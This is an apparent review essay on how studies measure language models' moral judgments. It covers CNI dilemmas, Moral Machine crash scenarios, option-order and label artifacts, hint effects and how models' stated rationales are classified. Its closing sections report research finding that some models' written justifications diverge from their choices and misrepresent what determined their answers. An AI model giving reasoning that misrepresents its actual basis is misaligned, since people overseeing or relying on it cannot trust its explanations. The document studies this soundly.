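Barabadi and colleagues gave ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a single scenario with the same four-part structure. Two variants asked about taking one's son off a ventilator, and both models followed the consequences in each. In the other two, the son will die unless he moves to a better hospital, but the move may infect nurses. ChatGPT approved the move when the infection would not kill the nurses and rejected it when it could, so all four of its answers followed the consequences. Claude rejected the move both times, citing public health. One scenario with one recorded answer per variant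 is too little data to estimate *C* reliably, but ChatGPT's answers make it unlikely that all language models are indifferent to consequences.

Larger studies of commercial models may be difficult to run. Wu and Deng warn that sensitive words in some of the dilemmas could make the set unsuitable for closed models such as GPT-4. If these models refused to answer some dilemmas, the experiment with the skip option suggests that the missing answers would skew the results.

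### Models that discuss a dilemma

Keshmirian and colleagues used the CNI dilemmas to study why groups of models judge differently from single ones. They tested GPT-4.1 and five open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3 32B and QwQ. In the solo condition, a model wrote one argument about a dilemma and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma over several rounds, with instructions to reach a consensus. Each copy then gave a final rating in private.

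Groups of models were more accepting of direct harm than models answering alone. In personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone to save five, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. In impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch, the ratings did not change significantly. All six models shifted in the same direction, though GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Even QwQ, the most accepting model on its own, averaged only 3.56 in personal dilemmas before discussion, below the neutral rating of 4, and GPT-4.1 averaged 2.66.

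In one published discussion, two copies of a model considered a parent in wartime who must hand over one child for fatal experiments or lose both. The first copy rated handing over a child 2 and the second rated it 3. They then took turns praising each other's points and raising their own scores until both reached 6. In private, one went up to 7. The later messages added very little. Each copy cited the other's higher score as a reason to raise its own, which looks more like mutual agreement than a fresh comparison of the lives at stake.

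The finding that discussion led to higher ratings is solid for these models, but the presence of other "participants" may not have caused the increase, because models in groups also wrote much more than models on their own. A fairer comparison would have let a single model reconsider its answer as many times as the groups did.

The explanation of the shift is much less certain. Keshmirian and colleagues first looked at the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and reported that impartial beneficence rose in groups when they pooled all the models. Their figures for individual models don't fit this. If a positive number means a higher rating in groups, as it does in their main results, impartial beneficence fell in five of the six models and instrumental harm rose in five.

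If the signs are right, discussion made most of the models more tolerant of harm and less impartial, which would fit their ratings in the personal dilemmas. If the signs are reversed, the models became more impartial but less tolerant of instrumental harm, and their greater acceptance of direct harm would be hard to explain. The published numbers don't show which reading is correct.

The analysis of the CNI dilemmas has similar problems. Keshmirian and colleagues did not report estimates of *C*, *N* or *I*. They compared group and solo ratings separately for each type of dilemma, and across all models they found a significant change only in dilemmas where acting both does more good and respects the norm. They interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences (*C*), with no change in *N* or *I*. But a higher *C*, a higher *N* and a lower *I* each make action more likely in these dilemmas,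 so a change in this type is the least useful for identifying which of the three changed.

This part of the study also counts both positive and negative coefficients as shifts towards the utilitarian option (+0.43 for GPT-4.1, −0.36 for QwQ and −0.87 for Llama). It defines the type of dilemma that changed as one where acting maximises welfare, but later describes it as one with the worst overall outcomes. So the profiles that Keshmirian and colleagues give to individual models, such as "The Utility Maximizer" for QwQ and "The Exception Handler" for GPT-4.1, are best treated as guesses.

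The answer is clearer for human groups. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that fitted the CNI model to people's choices and found that groups made more utilitarian choices only because they were more sensitive to consequences. We don't yet know whether the same is true of language models, but the existing ratings could probably help answer that.

### Breaking ordinary rules

Most moral rules are less absolute than the one against killing, and people readily accept exceptions to them. MoralExceptQA, from 2022, was an early test of when language models judge it acceptable to break everyday rules such as not cutting in line.

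*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) examines what makes models more willing to break a rule. Each of its deliberately ambiguous scenarios has three variations, which change the consequences, the emotions involved, or the relationships between the people. All three variations increased human participants' support for breaking the rule. Relationships had the largest effect, at 12 percentage points, and consequences had the smallest. Most language models showed the reverse pattern and responded most strongly to consequences.

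That result seems to conflict with the values of *C* near zero that Wu and Deng found. The scenarios may explain the difference, since the CNI dilemmas set consequences against killing or abandoning someone, whereas ambiguous cases leave more room for any consideration to change the verdict. The variations about consequences also stated the utilitarian argument explicitly, so the models may have responded more to the argument's wording than to the outcome. Only 20 people took part, so the human ranking is rather uncertain.

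Even where consequences matter, stating them doesn't usually change a model's decision. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared models' decisions on the same dilemmas with and without a statement of the consequences. Depending on the model, 73% to 97% of decisions stayed the same, including 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models may still have considered consequences in these cases, because a reader can often infer the likely outcome from the dilemma itself. A model that had already taken that outcome into account would have no reason to change its answer when the prompt stated it.

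Judging that a rule applies is also different from saying that one would follow it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates the two by asking whether it is right for someone to report another person, whether people do report, and what the model itself would do. A model could answer that reporting is right, but that most people would stay silent and that it would too. A study that asked only the first question would record that model as a firm supporter of the rule.

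Lying is harder to assess from the existing questions. The models that Barabadi and colleagues tested refused to lie on a CV, but that lie would have benefited only the liar. To find out how much weight a model gives honesty, researchers would have to vary the stakes, as the CNI dilemmas do, so that the lie saves someone's life in one version and spares them embarrassment in another.

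## How wording and answer format produce false classifications

Changing the stakes of a dilemma tests whether a model's verdict depends on something that matters morally. Researchers also need to change morally irrelevant details, such as which option comes first, and check that the verdict stays the same. A measurement artifact is a feature of a test that changes a model's answer without changing the moral question. Yes–no bias is one source of artifacts, and option order, labels, rating scales and unintended hints in the prompt can also produce them. An artifact leads to a false classification when it favours the answer that researchers count as utilitarian or deontological.

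### How a preferred position can look like a moral view

Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 dilemmas, each with a larger and a smaller group to save. The first option saves the larger group in 75 of them. The model picks the first option 80% of the time, regardless of content. It will therefore save the larger group in about 65 dilemmas, 60 of those 75 and 5 of the other 25. If the researcher expects 50 from a model with no moral tendency, they will wrongly report a utilitarian one.

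If the larger group comes first in exactly half the dilemmas, the same model saves it 50 times: in 40 of the 50 dilemmas where it comes first and 10 of the 50 where it comes second. If the larger group comes first in a share *q* of the dilemmas and the model picks the first option with probability *f*, it saves the larger group with probability *qf* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*). When *q* is ½, this probability is ½ for any *f*. A model that always saves the larger group scores 100 in both designs, so balancing the order removes the false preference without hiding a real one.

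### Takemoto's crash dilemmas

The 75% in the example comes from *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024), which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on scenarios from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars whose brakes fail. Each prompt described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked which was better. The study randomly generated 50,000 scenarios, but GPT-4 answered only 10,000 because of the cost. The two groups at risk could differ in size, species, age, social status, fitness or gender. The scenarios also differed in whether the car swerved, whether it endangered passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were obeying the signal.

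For each attribute, Takemoto calculated how much more likely a model was to spare a group with it than a group with the alternative. A score of 1 for group size means the model always spared the larger group, and 0 means size made no difference. The share of scenarios in which a model picked one of the two cases ranged from about 80% (Llama 2) to nearly 100% (PaLM 2), and Takemoto left out the other replies.

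Takemoto concluded that most of the models, like most people, favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, often more strongly than people do. PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving the smaller group. When Takemoto asked it why, its stated reason was often that its choice would cause fewer deaths, even though it had just sacrificed the larger group.

### Oh and Demberg's reanalysis

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 2 and got almost identical results. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 chose "(B)" nearly every time it gave a valid answer, and almost all its apparent moral preferences reversed.

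Oh and Demberg checked how the original code had arranged the answer options. In the scenarios about group size, Case 1 was the option that favoured the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times. It also favoured pets, men, older people, fitter people and people of higher status about three times as often as the alternatives. In the scenarios that set passengers against pedestrians, each alternative always had the same label. A model could therefore appear to have several moral preferences just because it favoured one label.

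Oh and Demberg generated new scenarios with balanced options and tried 16 versions of the prompt on four open models. The versions differed in labels, order, punctuation or phrasing but kept the same two outcomes. The table gives the percentage of valid answers that changed after two of these edits, and the percentage of scenarios in which the model chose the same outcome in all 16 versions.

| Model | Labels changed to "(A)" and "(B)" | Outcomes swapped | Same choice in all 16 versions |
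|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53 | 52 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 78 | <0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 43 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20 | 19 | 13 |

Even the largest model changed a fifth of its answers when only the labels changed.

### Which of Takemoto's conclusions survive

Llama 2's reported moral profile isn't valid, and PaLM 2's is doubtful. Takemoto reported that PaLM 2 favoured humans, women, less fit people, people of lower status and smaller groups. The option labelled "Case 2" favoured each of these about three times as often as "Case 1" did, so a preference for the label "Case 2" could explain all five preferences. It would also explain why PaLM 2's reasons didn't match its choices. But Oh and Demberg didn't retest PaLM 2, so this is only a guess.

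The conclusion that GPT-4 favours larger groups and humans is much safer. Choosing Case 1 usually spared the larger group, while choosing Case 2 usually spared the humans, so a preference for one label can't produce both results. It also can't produce a score above about 0.5 on either attribute. For example, a model that always picked Case 1 would spare 75% of the larger groups and 25% of the smaller ones, and the score is the difference between the two. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, a follow-up by Takemoto's group, reports scores above 0.9 for GPT-4 on both attributes.

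The follow-up tested 52 models with the same method, so it probably had the same imbalance. The imbalance matters most in the comparison between passengers and pedestrians, where a label preference alone could produce any score. Gemini 1.5 Flash went from −0.7 (favouring passengers) to 0.7 (favouring pedestrians) between versions, which may reflect a change in its moral preferences or only in the label it tends to choose.

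Oh and Demberg also gave the open models about 1,000 balanced dilemmas for each attribute, in which the groups differed only in that attribute. They compared three prompts at a time and counted a verdict as changed unless all three answers agreed, so random guessing would produce a change in 75% of comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B changed its verdict in 16% of comparisons about humans and pets and 22% of those about group size. For age, status, fitness and gender, the rates ranged from 45% to 70%. Nearly half of the changes on group size came from one unusual format that listed Case 2 before Case 1. The preferences for humans and for larger groups are therefore also fairly stable across prompts in this model.

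Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in such dilemmas. They support this with a control in which one option killed people and the other killed nobody. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly about 99% of the time with "Case" labels, so it could follow the task. But a model that gives equal weight to the lives of men and women has no moral reason to prefer either option, and may as well choose by label. Unstable answers about gender are therefore weak evidence of a failure to reason, and giving equal weight may even be right.

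### Separating position from label

In most prompts the first option is also labeled "Case 1" or "A", so a preference for the first position looks the same as a preference for its label. Oh and Demberg separated the two by swapping the labels while leaving the outcomes in place. Mistral 7B changed its choice of outcome only 10% of the time when the labels were swapped, but 78% of the time when the outcomes were swapped and the labels stayed in place. This looks more like a position preference than the label preference they describe, because a model that always picked "Case 1" would have changed its choice of outcome in both tests.

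The two preferences have different causes. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) cites earlier work that traces position effects to uncertainty between the leading options, and label effects to a preference for particular tokens. For example, a model may be more likely to produce "A" than "B", whatever the letters stand for. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, cites evidence that the label usually matters more than the position.

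The direction of these effects is hard to predict. Huang found that when the options were "yes" and "no", the Gemini models favoured the first one listed, while the Claude models with sizable position effects favoured the last. With other labels, the same model sometimes favoured the opposite position. So researchers can't measure a model's position preference once and subtract it from later results.

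### The direction of a rating scale

A model may favour high numbers on a rating scale whatever they mean. Marraffini and colleagues reversed the scale in some of their instructions to cancel out this preference. For example, a model that always answers 6 gets a utilitarian-looking 6 on the normal scale and a 2 on the reversed one, which average to a neutral 4.

A tendency to agree with every statement needs a different correction. *MAEBE* (2025), a study of how groups of models behave, reversed both the statement and the scale. A model that agrees with everything then gives the utilitarian answer to the original statement and the opposite answer to the reversed one, so the two answers cancel out. A high number is the utilitarian answer both times, however, so a preference for high numbers doesn't cancel out, and a questionnaire needs both corrections.

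To measure how much such details matter, Huang asked models to rate the same options in 24 formats. On a scale from −1 to 1, the estimates typically varied by 0.14 between equivalent formats, much less than the largest effects Huang found with yes-or-no questions. About 45% of the variation between formats came from whether the question used "acceptable", "right" or "should", and 20% came from the direction of the scale. Whether the scale ran to 10 or to 100 made almost no difference.

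### Hints that push toward one answer

Prompts often contain text besides the dilemma, such as a remark about what the user would prefer. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) measured how such remarks, or hints, affect five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with and without reasoning. In the main task, a model chose which of two groups to save, such as five young people or six old people. The researchers asked each question without a hint, with a hint favouring one group, and with the same hint favouring the other, and they balanced the option order and group sizes. Some hints expressed a personal preference or cited a survey, while others gave three examples of earlier choices.

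The hints shifted the models' choices by 15 percentage points on average, whereas repeating the questions without a hint shifted them by 1.1 points. The average shift from hints was 17.7 points on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and 12.3 points on DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday conflicts between values.

Testing hints in both directions revealed effects that a one-way test would have missed. In 44% of cases where a model had shown no detectable preference between two groups, the hint was significantly more effective in one direction than in the other. Some hints also backfired, pushing the model away from the group they favoured. Backfires made up 18% of the statistically significant effects in the main task and 10.5% on BBQ, but only 0.2% on DailyDilemmas.

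In one example, DeepSeek normally saved the six old people. It saved the young in five of eight replies after a hint in their favour, and in six of eight after a hint in favour of the old. Since the old people were the larger group, both hints made DeepSeek look less utilitarian. When models reasoned before answering and the hint backfired, they often mentioned fairness or discrimination, so they may have been overcorrecting for apparent bias in the request.

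Reasoning made the models less responsive to personal preferences and emotional appeals in this task, but it more than tripled the effect of the examples. Apparently the models treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to follow. Researchers therefore still need to test for the effect of hints when they ask a model to reason.

Some of these shifts may be reasonable. A survey could be relevant evidence about what the public wants, and Blandfort and colleagues accept that a model should sometimes respond to context. It's harder to see why a user's personal preference should decide which strangers survive. The main task involved groups of people, not breaking moral rules, so answers to the footbridge case may be more or less sensitive to hints than answers to the main task.

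Backfires also occur in more realistic cases. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) edited 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheung and colleagues also used, and gave them to four models. Adding a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made the models slightly more likely to blame the writer. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than repeating the same prompt would. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24%, but some of these changes may be reasonable, since a neutral narrator can be more credible than someone defending their own conduct.

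### Familiar dilemmas

As Madur warned, a model may answer a famous dilemma by repeating the well-known verdict. This produces a false classification if the model would judge the same case differently in an unfamiliar form.

One way to check for recall is to make a small edit that changes the moral question. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, matched human judgments on 30 existing scenarios, but less well after such edits. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models largely rated the two as equally moral. The models may have been recalling the familiar version or giving too little weight to one word. Either way, their agreement with people on the original scenarios was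 misleading.

Researchers can also write new dilemmas, as Fränken and colleagues did. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) introduced MoralChoice, a collection with 680 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, and *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* drew on it instead of trolley and lifeboat cases. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) used 12 scenarios based on an unpublished database. The protection is temporary, because published scenarios can end up in the training data of later models. MoralChoice has been public since 2023, so it probably offers little protection now.

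### Forced choices and open answers

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also compared answer formats. In the standard format, the model had to choose from a fixed set of verdicts about who was at fault. In the open format, it received only the post, with no instructions. The share of replies that put the blame on the writer alone fell from 38% to 9%, and about a fifth of the open replies gave no verdict. Without instructions to judge, the models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice.

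Overall, 55% of verdicts on the unedited posts differed between the two formats. Part of this may come from the scoring, because another model had to sort the open replies into the same categories as the fixed verdicts. When two people sorted a sample of the replies, they agreed on only 66%, though they agreed on 89% when they just had to decide whether the post's writer was at fault. But even when no sorting was needed, asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 23% of verdicts.

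Huang's result was more reassuring. After Huang balanced the wording of the questions, the decisions models stated in their own words correlated at 0.87 with their yes-or-no answers. The two studies' results probably differ because Huang's open prompts still demanded a decision, in one case with the words "You must decide". If so, the demand for a verdict affects the reply more than the fixed options do. A forced choice can show which option a model prefers, but it doesn't reliably predict what the model would tell a user who describes a problem without asking for a verdict.

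*From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that models' moral preferences depended on whether the models judged one option at a time or chose among several. GPT-4o was the most consistent and Llama 3 70B the least.

### What a sound test needs

Each moral alternative should appear equally often in every position and under every label. Researchers should vary position and label separately to tell which one affects the answer. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes presenting both orders as standard practice. Balancing also works with more than two options. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten responses to cultural dilemmas and somewhat favoured the first position. This preference gave no culture an advantage, because each culture's response appeared about equally often in every position.

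Researchers also need to report how many individual verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The Korean model in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* could answer a question or say the answer was unknown. Using one fixed order changed its overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.2 points, but 7.8% of questions switched between the two kinds of answer depending on the order. Repeating the same prompt shows how many such switches happen even when the order stays the same.

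A model that rates every act 4 out of 7 will pass any test of rewording, so a sound test should also include changes that ought to alter the verdict, such as making the harm pointless, and easy cases, such as Oh and Demberg's choice between killing people and killing nobody. It should use unfamiliar dilemmas, apply any hint in both directions, and record open-ended answers as well as forced choices.

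Even a balanced test can give results that depend on its wording. Using neutral letters in place of "yes" and "no", Huang found that GPT-5.6 Luna strongly tended to approve whatever the question proposed (0.42 out of a maximum of 1). When Huang reworded the whole question instead of changing a single verb, the estimate fell to between 0.07 and 0.13. A test is therefore worth repeating with differently constructed questions before attributing the result to the model.

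### Whether people are any more consistent

People's moral judgments also shift with the order and wording of questions, but we don't conclude from this that people have no moral views. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?*, it is unsettled whether these effects are larger in models. Cheung and colleagues found that reversing the question changed models' answers at least twice as much as people's, but they tested older models. Oh and Demberg assert that small changes to a prompt wouldn't substantially affect people's values, but they didn't test people.

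An answer can depend on wording even when the respondent has a moral view. In both Huang's dilemmas and the Reddit posts, wording mattered most where a model was already undecided or inconsistent, and clear preferences mostly held. Even so, answers to a single prompt aren't enough to classify a model. Human answers also depend on the order of options, so psychologists show each order to half the participants, which cancels out a general preference for the first option. Sending a model the same prompt 1,000 times gives a more precise percentage but doesn't remove the bias, because the same wording and order affect every reply.

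## The reasons models give and the verdicts they reach

A model's verdict on a dilemma doesn't reveal its rationale, which is the reason it states for the verdict. Suppose one model condemns the surgeon in Transplant because patients would stop trusting hospitals if such killings became known. Its verdict is deontological, but its rationale is about consequences. Another model might choose to divert the trolley in the switch case, which is the utilitarian verdict, but give the deontological reasons that bystanders have a duty to rescue people and that diverting the trolley doesn't use the one person as a means.

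Models can also reach the same verdict as people but give a different reason, which a comparison of verdicts alone would miss. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports this for questions about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty, such as whether nice weather means someone needn't return a borrowed book. People often rejected excuses as irrelevant to the duty, whereas models much more often called something in the situation morally wrong.

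### Sixteen rationales in 640 crash dilemmas

Samway and colleagues classified the rationales that 85 models gave for their choices in 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car. The dilemmas varied the gender, age, social status and fitness of the people at risk, and the size of the two groups. After reading about 100 replies, the researchers listed 16 common rationales and sorted them into two families.

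| Consequentialist | Deontological |
|---|---|
| Save the most lives | Treat everyone as morally equal (egalitarianism) |
| Save whoever will live longest | Save the vulnerable |
| Save whoever will contribute most to society | Save the underprivileged |
| Save whoever has already contributed most | Save the innocent before wrongdoers |
| Save whoever has the most dependents | Choose at random |
| Save whoever would most inspire others | Follow the law |
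| Save the strong, who are likelier to survive | Give weight to animals' well-being |
| Save the weak, so that everyone may survive | Favour humans over animals |

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each explanation and listed the rationales it found, most relevant first. To check its labels, one graduate student in machine learning labelled 64 replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and a second student labelled eight. The judge's F1 score was 0.82, where 1 means its labels matched the human labels exactly, and missed or extra labels lower the score. The students checked only replies in which a model had reasoned before deciding, so the judge's accuracy on explanations written after the decision is unknown.

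Samway and colleagues then calculated two scores. The first, the balance of rationales, is the consequentialist share minus the deontological share. It runs from −1 (all deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist). The first rationale in a reply has a weight of 1, the second ½ and the third ⅓, so a reply with one consequentialist rationale followed by one deontological rationale scores (1 − ½)/(1 + ½), or about 0.33. The second score is how often a model saves the larger group when the groups differ in size. It runs from 0 to 1, and a model that chose at random would score 0.5.

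Every model gave more consequentialist rationales when the groups differed in size than when they were equal, as expected, since the number of lives favours one option only if the numbers differ. A model's overall balance therefore depends on how many dilemmas of each kind the researchers include. This difference between the two kinds was greater in more capable models, as measured by a general knowledge test, but capability had no clear relationship with the overall balance. When models reasoned first, the balance averaged 0.36 in dilemmas about age and −0.14 in dilemmas about gender, perhaps because people discuss age in terms of years left to live and gender in terms of discrimination.

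### Reasons before and after a decision

Samway and colleagues asked models for their reasoning before the decision in one condition and after it in the other. When models reasoned first, the balance averaged 0.05 and the larger-group score 0.79. When they decided first, the figures were 0.23 and 0.64. Reasoning first therefore made the models' rationales look more deontological and their verdicts more utilitarian. Across models, the two scores were not strongly correlated.

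A model that has to decide at once may rely on associations from its training data, such as those between kinds of people and their perceived worth, and then construct a consequentialist justification for its choice.

A simpler explanation for the verdicts may be that some models more often pick an option by its position. The models that most often saved the larger group also kept the same choices when the researchers swapped the order of the options. Suppose a model saves the larger group based on the content in a share *c* of the dilemmas, and picks by position in the rest. If each group comes first equally often, its larger-group score will be *c* + (1 − *c*)/2. A score of 0.64 then gives a *c* of 28%, and 0.79 gives 58%. On this assumption, reasoning first makes models respond to the content of a dilemma more often, without changing how much they value saving more people.

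The task may also explain some of the difference in rationales. When the groups are the same size, "everyone is equal" is no reason to save one group over the other. A model that has already chosen must justify its choice by some difference between the groups, and many of the differences on the list, such as life expectancy or contributions to society, count as consequentialist reasons.

The two conditions also used different labels for the reasoning. Samway and colleagues called it a "Scratchpad" when it came first and "Reasoning" when it came second, because models kept writing a "Scratchpad" first even when told to decide first. A scratchpad suggests rough notes about both sides, while reasoning after a decision suggests an argument for it.

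### Reasoning models and their counterparts

Samway and colleagues also paired six reasoning models with similar ordinary models, which they prompted to reason before deciding. The R1 Llama models in the table are Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1. Each cell gives the ordinary model's score, then the reasoning model's.

| Ordinary model and reasoning model | Balance of rationales | Larger-group score |
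|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, QwQ 32B | −0.09, 0.18 | 0.77, 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning off and on | −0.04, 0.13 | 0.92, 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning off and on | −0.23, −0.01 | 0.95, 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, R1 Llama 8B | −0.08, 0.26 | 0.58, 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, R1 Llama 70B | −0.12, −0.09 | 0.74, 0.99 |
| DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 | 0.09, 0.05 | 0.94, 0.96 |

The reasoning model gave more consequentialist rationales in five of the six pairs, though the difference between the 70B Llama models was negligible. All six reasoning models chose to save the larger group more often than their counterparts did.

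In the crash dilemmas, the car will kill one group or the other, and neither option uses a person as a means. A deontologist can save the larger group without breaking any rule, so a model that scores high on saving the larger group might still refuse to push the stranger off the footbridge. Because the dilemmas don't test whether a model would sacrifice someone, these results don't show a "utilitarian turn" in reasoning models.

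### Whether the labels fit the theories

Several rationales could be either deontological or utilitarian, most importantly egalitarianism. Samway and colleagues class it as deontological, but utilitarians also hold that everyone's welfare counts equally, which is why they think five deaths are worse than one. In the study, models that cited egalitarianism more often also tended to save the larger group more often. A rationale labeled egalitarian may therefore often be the first step of a utilitarian argument.

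For example, one published reply came from a model that had to choose between saving two criminals and saving two women. It wrote that from "a utilitarian perspective" there was no reason to prefer either group, and then saved the criminals because they came first. The judge labelled the reply with egalitarianism and choosing at random, which both count as deontological. But a utilitarian who knew nothing else about the four people could also be indifferent.

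Saving the vulnerable might express a duty to protect the weak, or a belief that children have more life to lose. Favouring humans over animals could follow from respect for human dignity, or from a belief that humans are capable of greater welfare. Utilitarians have long argued for giving weight to animals' well-being. The two rationales about animals probably had little effect on the results, though, since animals aren't among the characteristics the dilemmas varied.

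Saving someone for their past contributions counts as a consequentialist rationale, but it seems to be about what people deserve, since saving them can't change what they have already contributed.

Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some rationales could fit either theory, and that their consequentialist family mostly reflects act utilitarianism. So the difference between 0.05 and 0.23 is good evidence that models write different things before and after deciding, but weaker evidence that they change from one moral theory to another. If egalitarianism makes up much of the deontological reasoning before a decision, reclassifying that one label as consequentialist could remove the difference.

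The labels also don't show which rationale settled the choice. In another published reply, a model choosing between an elderly woman and an elderly man mentioned future contributions and dependents, said it had no information about either, and saved the woman because society tends to put women first. The judge still listed future contributions and dependents as rationales. Blandfort and colleagues used a finer scheme for their own forced choices, with a separate category for rationales that a model raises without clearly committing to them.

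### Several theories in one answer

A single balance score can also hide changes within a reply. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps. Another model then divided 100 points for each step among five moral theories, including Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism. The theory with the most points changed in 55% to 58% of the transitions between steps, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16% to 18% of the answers.

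These figures probably overstate how much the reasoning changed. The leading theory typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift in emphasis could produce a new leader. The instructions also differed between steps. All three models leaned towards utilitarianism in the third step, where they were told to evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and the researchers acknowledge that this wording may invite a comparison of harms and benefits. Still, if the leading theory were random at each step, it would stay the same throughout in less than 1% of answers. The models' reasoning therefore had some continuity, but most answers mixed considerations that different theories emphasise. Ordinary moral advice does this too, and it isn't necessarily inconsistent.

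### Justifications that contradict the choice

Sometimes a model argues for one option and picks the other. In one of Samway and colleagues' dilemmas, a model had to choose between saving five men and saving five homeless people. It wrote that the groups were equal in number but that it might be slightly better to save the group with higher social standing. It then saved the homeless people. The judge labelled the reasoning as saving the underprivileged, the opposite of what the model had argued, so the data don't show the contradiction.

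Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for such mismatches in more than 600 replies from 13 models. The six dilemmas included the trolley problem and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife. Judge models scored the replies by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stages involve avoiding punishment and pursuing self-interest, the middle ones involve social expectations and rules, and the highest two involve abstract principles.

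Justifications and choices broadly agreed, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models consistently gave justifications from the highest two stages for choices that fitted the third or fourth. The gaps were largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in the large reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. Kasat and colleagues call this mismatch "moral decoupling" and suggest that training has taught models to sound morally mature without teaching them to reason that way.

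The mismatch is less clear than it would be if a model argued for one option and then chose the other. Kohlberg's stages describe kinds of reasons, and people can reach the same choice for many reasons. Someone could say Heinz should not steal the drug because stealing is illegal, or because everyone has a right to their property. Scoring that answer as a fourth-stage choice assumes the first reason. Since 86% of replies were placed in one of the top two stages, the gaps probably depend heavily on how the judges scored the choices. Kasat and colleagues also had no human labels to check the judges against.

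The stages don't separate deontology from utilitarianism either, because both theories rest on abstract principles. So although the study provides some evidence that justifications and choices can diverge, it can't show that a model argues like a deontologist and chooses like a utilitarian.

In an earlier experiment, two models' stated values predicted their moral judgments less well than people's stated values predicted theirs. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, describes this 2024 experiment by Nunes and colleagues with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The values that the models endorsed in one questionnaire explained 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgments of concrete cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

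### Judging the reasoning instead of the verdict

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts. Thirty-three asked models to justify their verdicts, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, but none tested whether the justifications were the real basis for the verdicts.

Snoswell and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating one verdict as correct in dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. They would instead check whether a model's verdicts fall within a reasonable range, and whether it gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. A utilitarian and a deontologist could both do well by these standards.

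*MoReBench* (2025) is a test that fits part of this proposal. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote its 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. The criteria include identifying who is affected, weighing conflicting considerations and avoiding harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, and a judge model decides which ones a model's reasoning meets.

To check that the criteria didn't favour one verdict, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. A high score therefore indicates a thorough argument, whichever option it supports.

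Averaged over 14 reasoning models, the written thinking satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. (The paper's text gives lower averages, 77.5% and 41.5%, which don't match its figures for individual models.) The 48% figure partly reflects limited access, because the researchers usually had only a summary of the thinking for closed models such as Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 27% of the logical criteria in its thinking and 68% in its final answer, so the summary may have omitted some of the missing steps.

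In a smaller set of 150 scenarios, the developers told models which of five theories to follow. The models' thinking scored about equally well under Kantian deontology (66 out of 100) and act utilitarianism (65), and worst under a theory based on bargaining between self-interested people (57). Since the models can argue almost equally well from either of the first two theories when told to, a good utilitarian argument is weak evidence that a model is committed to utilitarianism.

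### Whether written reasoning produces the verdict

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer can affect the answer, but it doesn't necessarily show what determined the answer. The order of the options or a familiar phrase may incline a model towards one option before it starts writing, and the model may then write an argument for that option. Kasat and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models' written reasoning misrepresented what had determined their answers. The later experiments included the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

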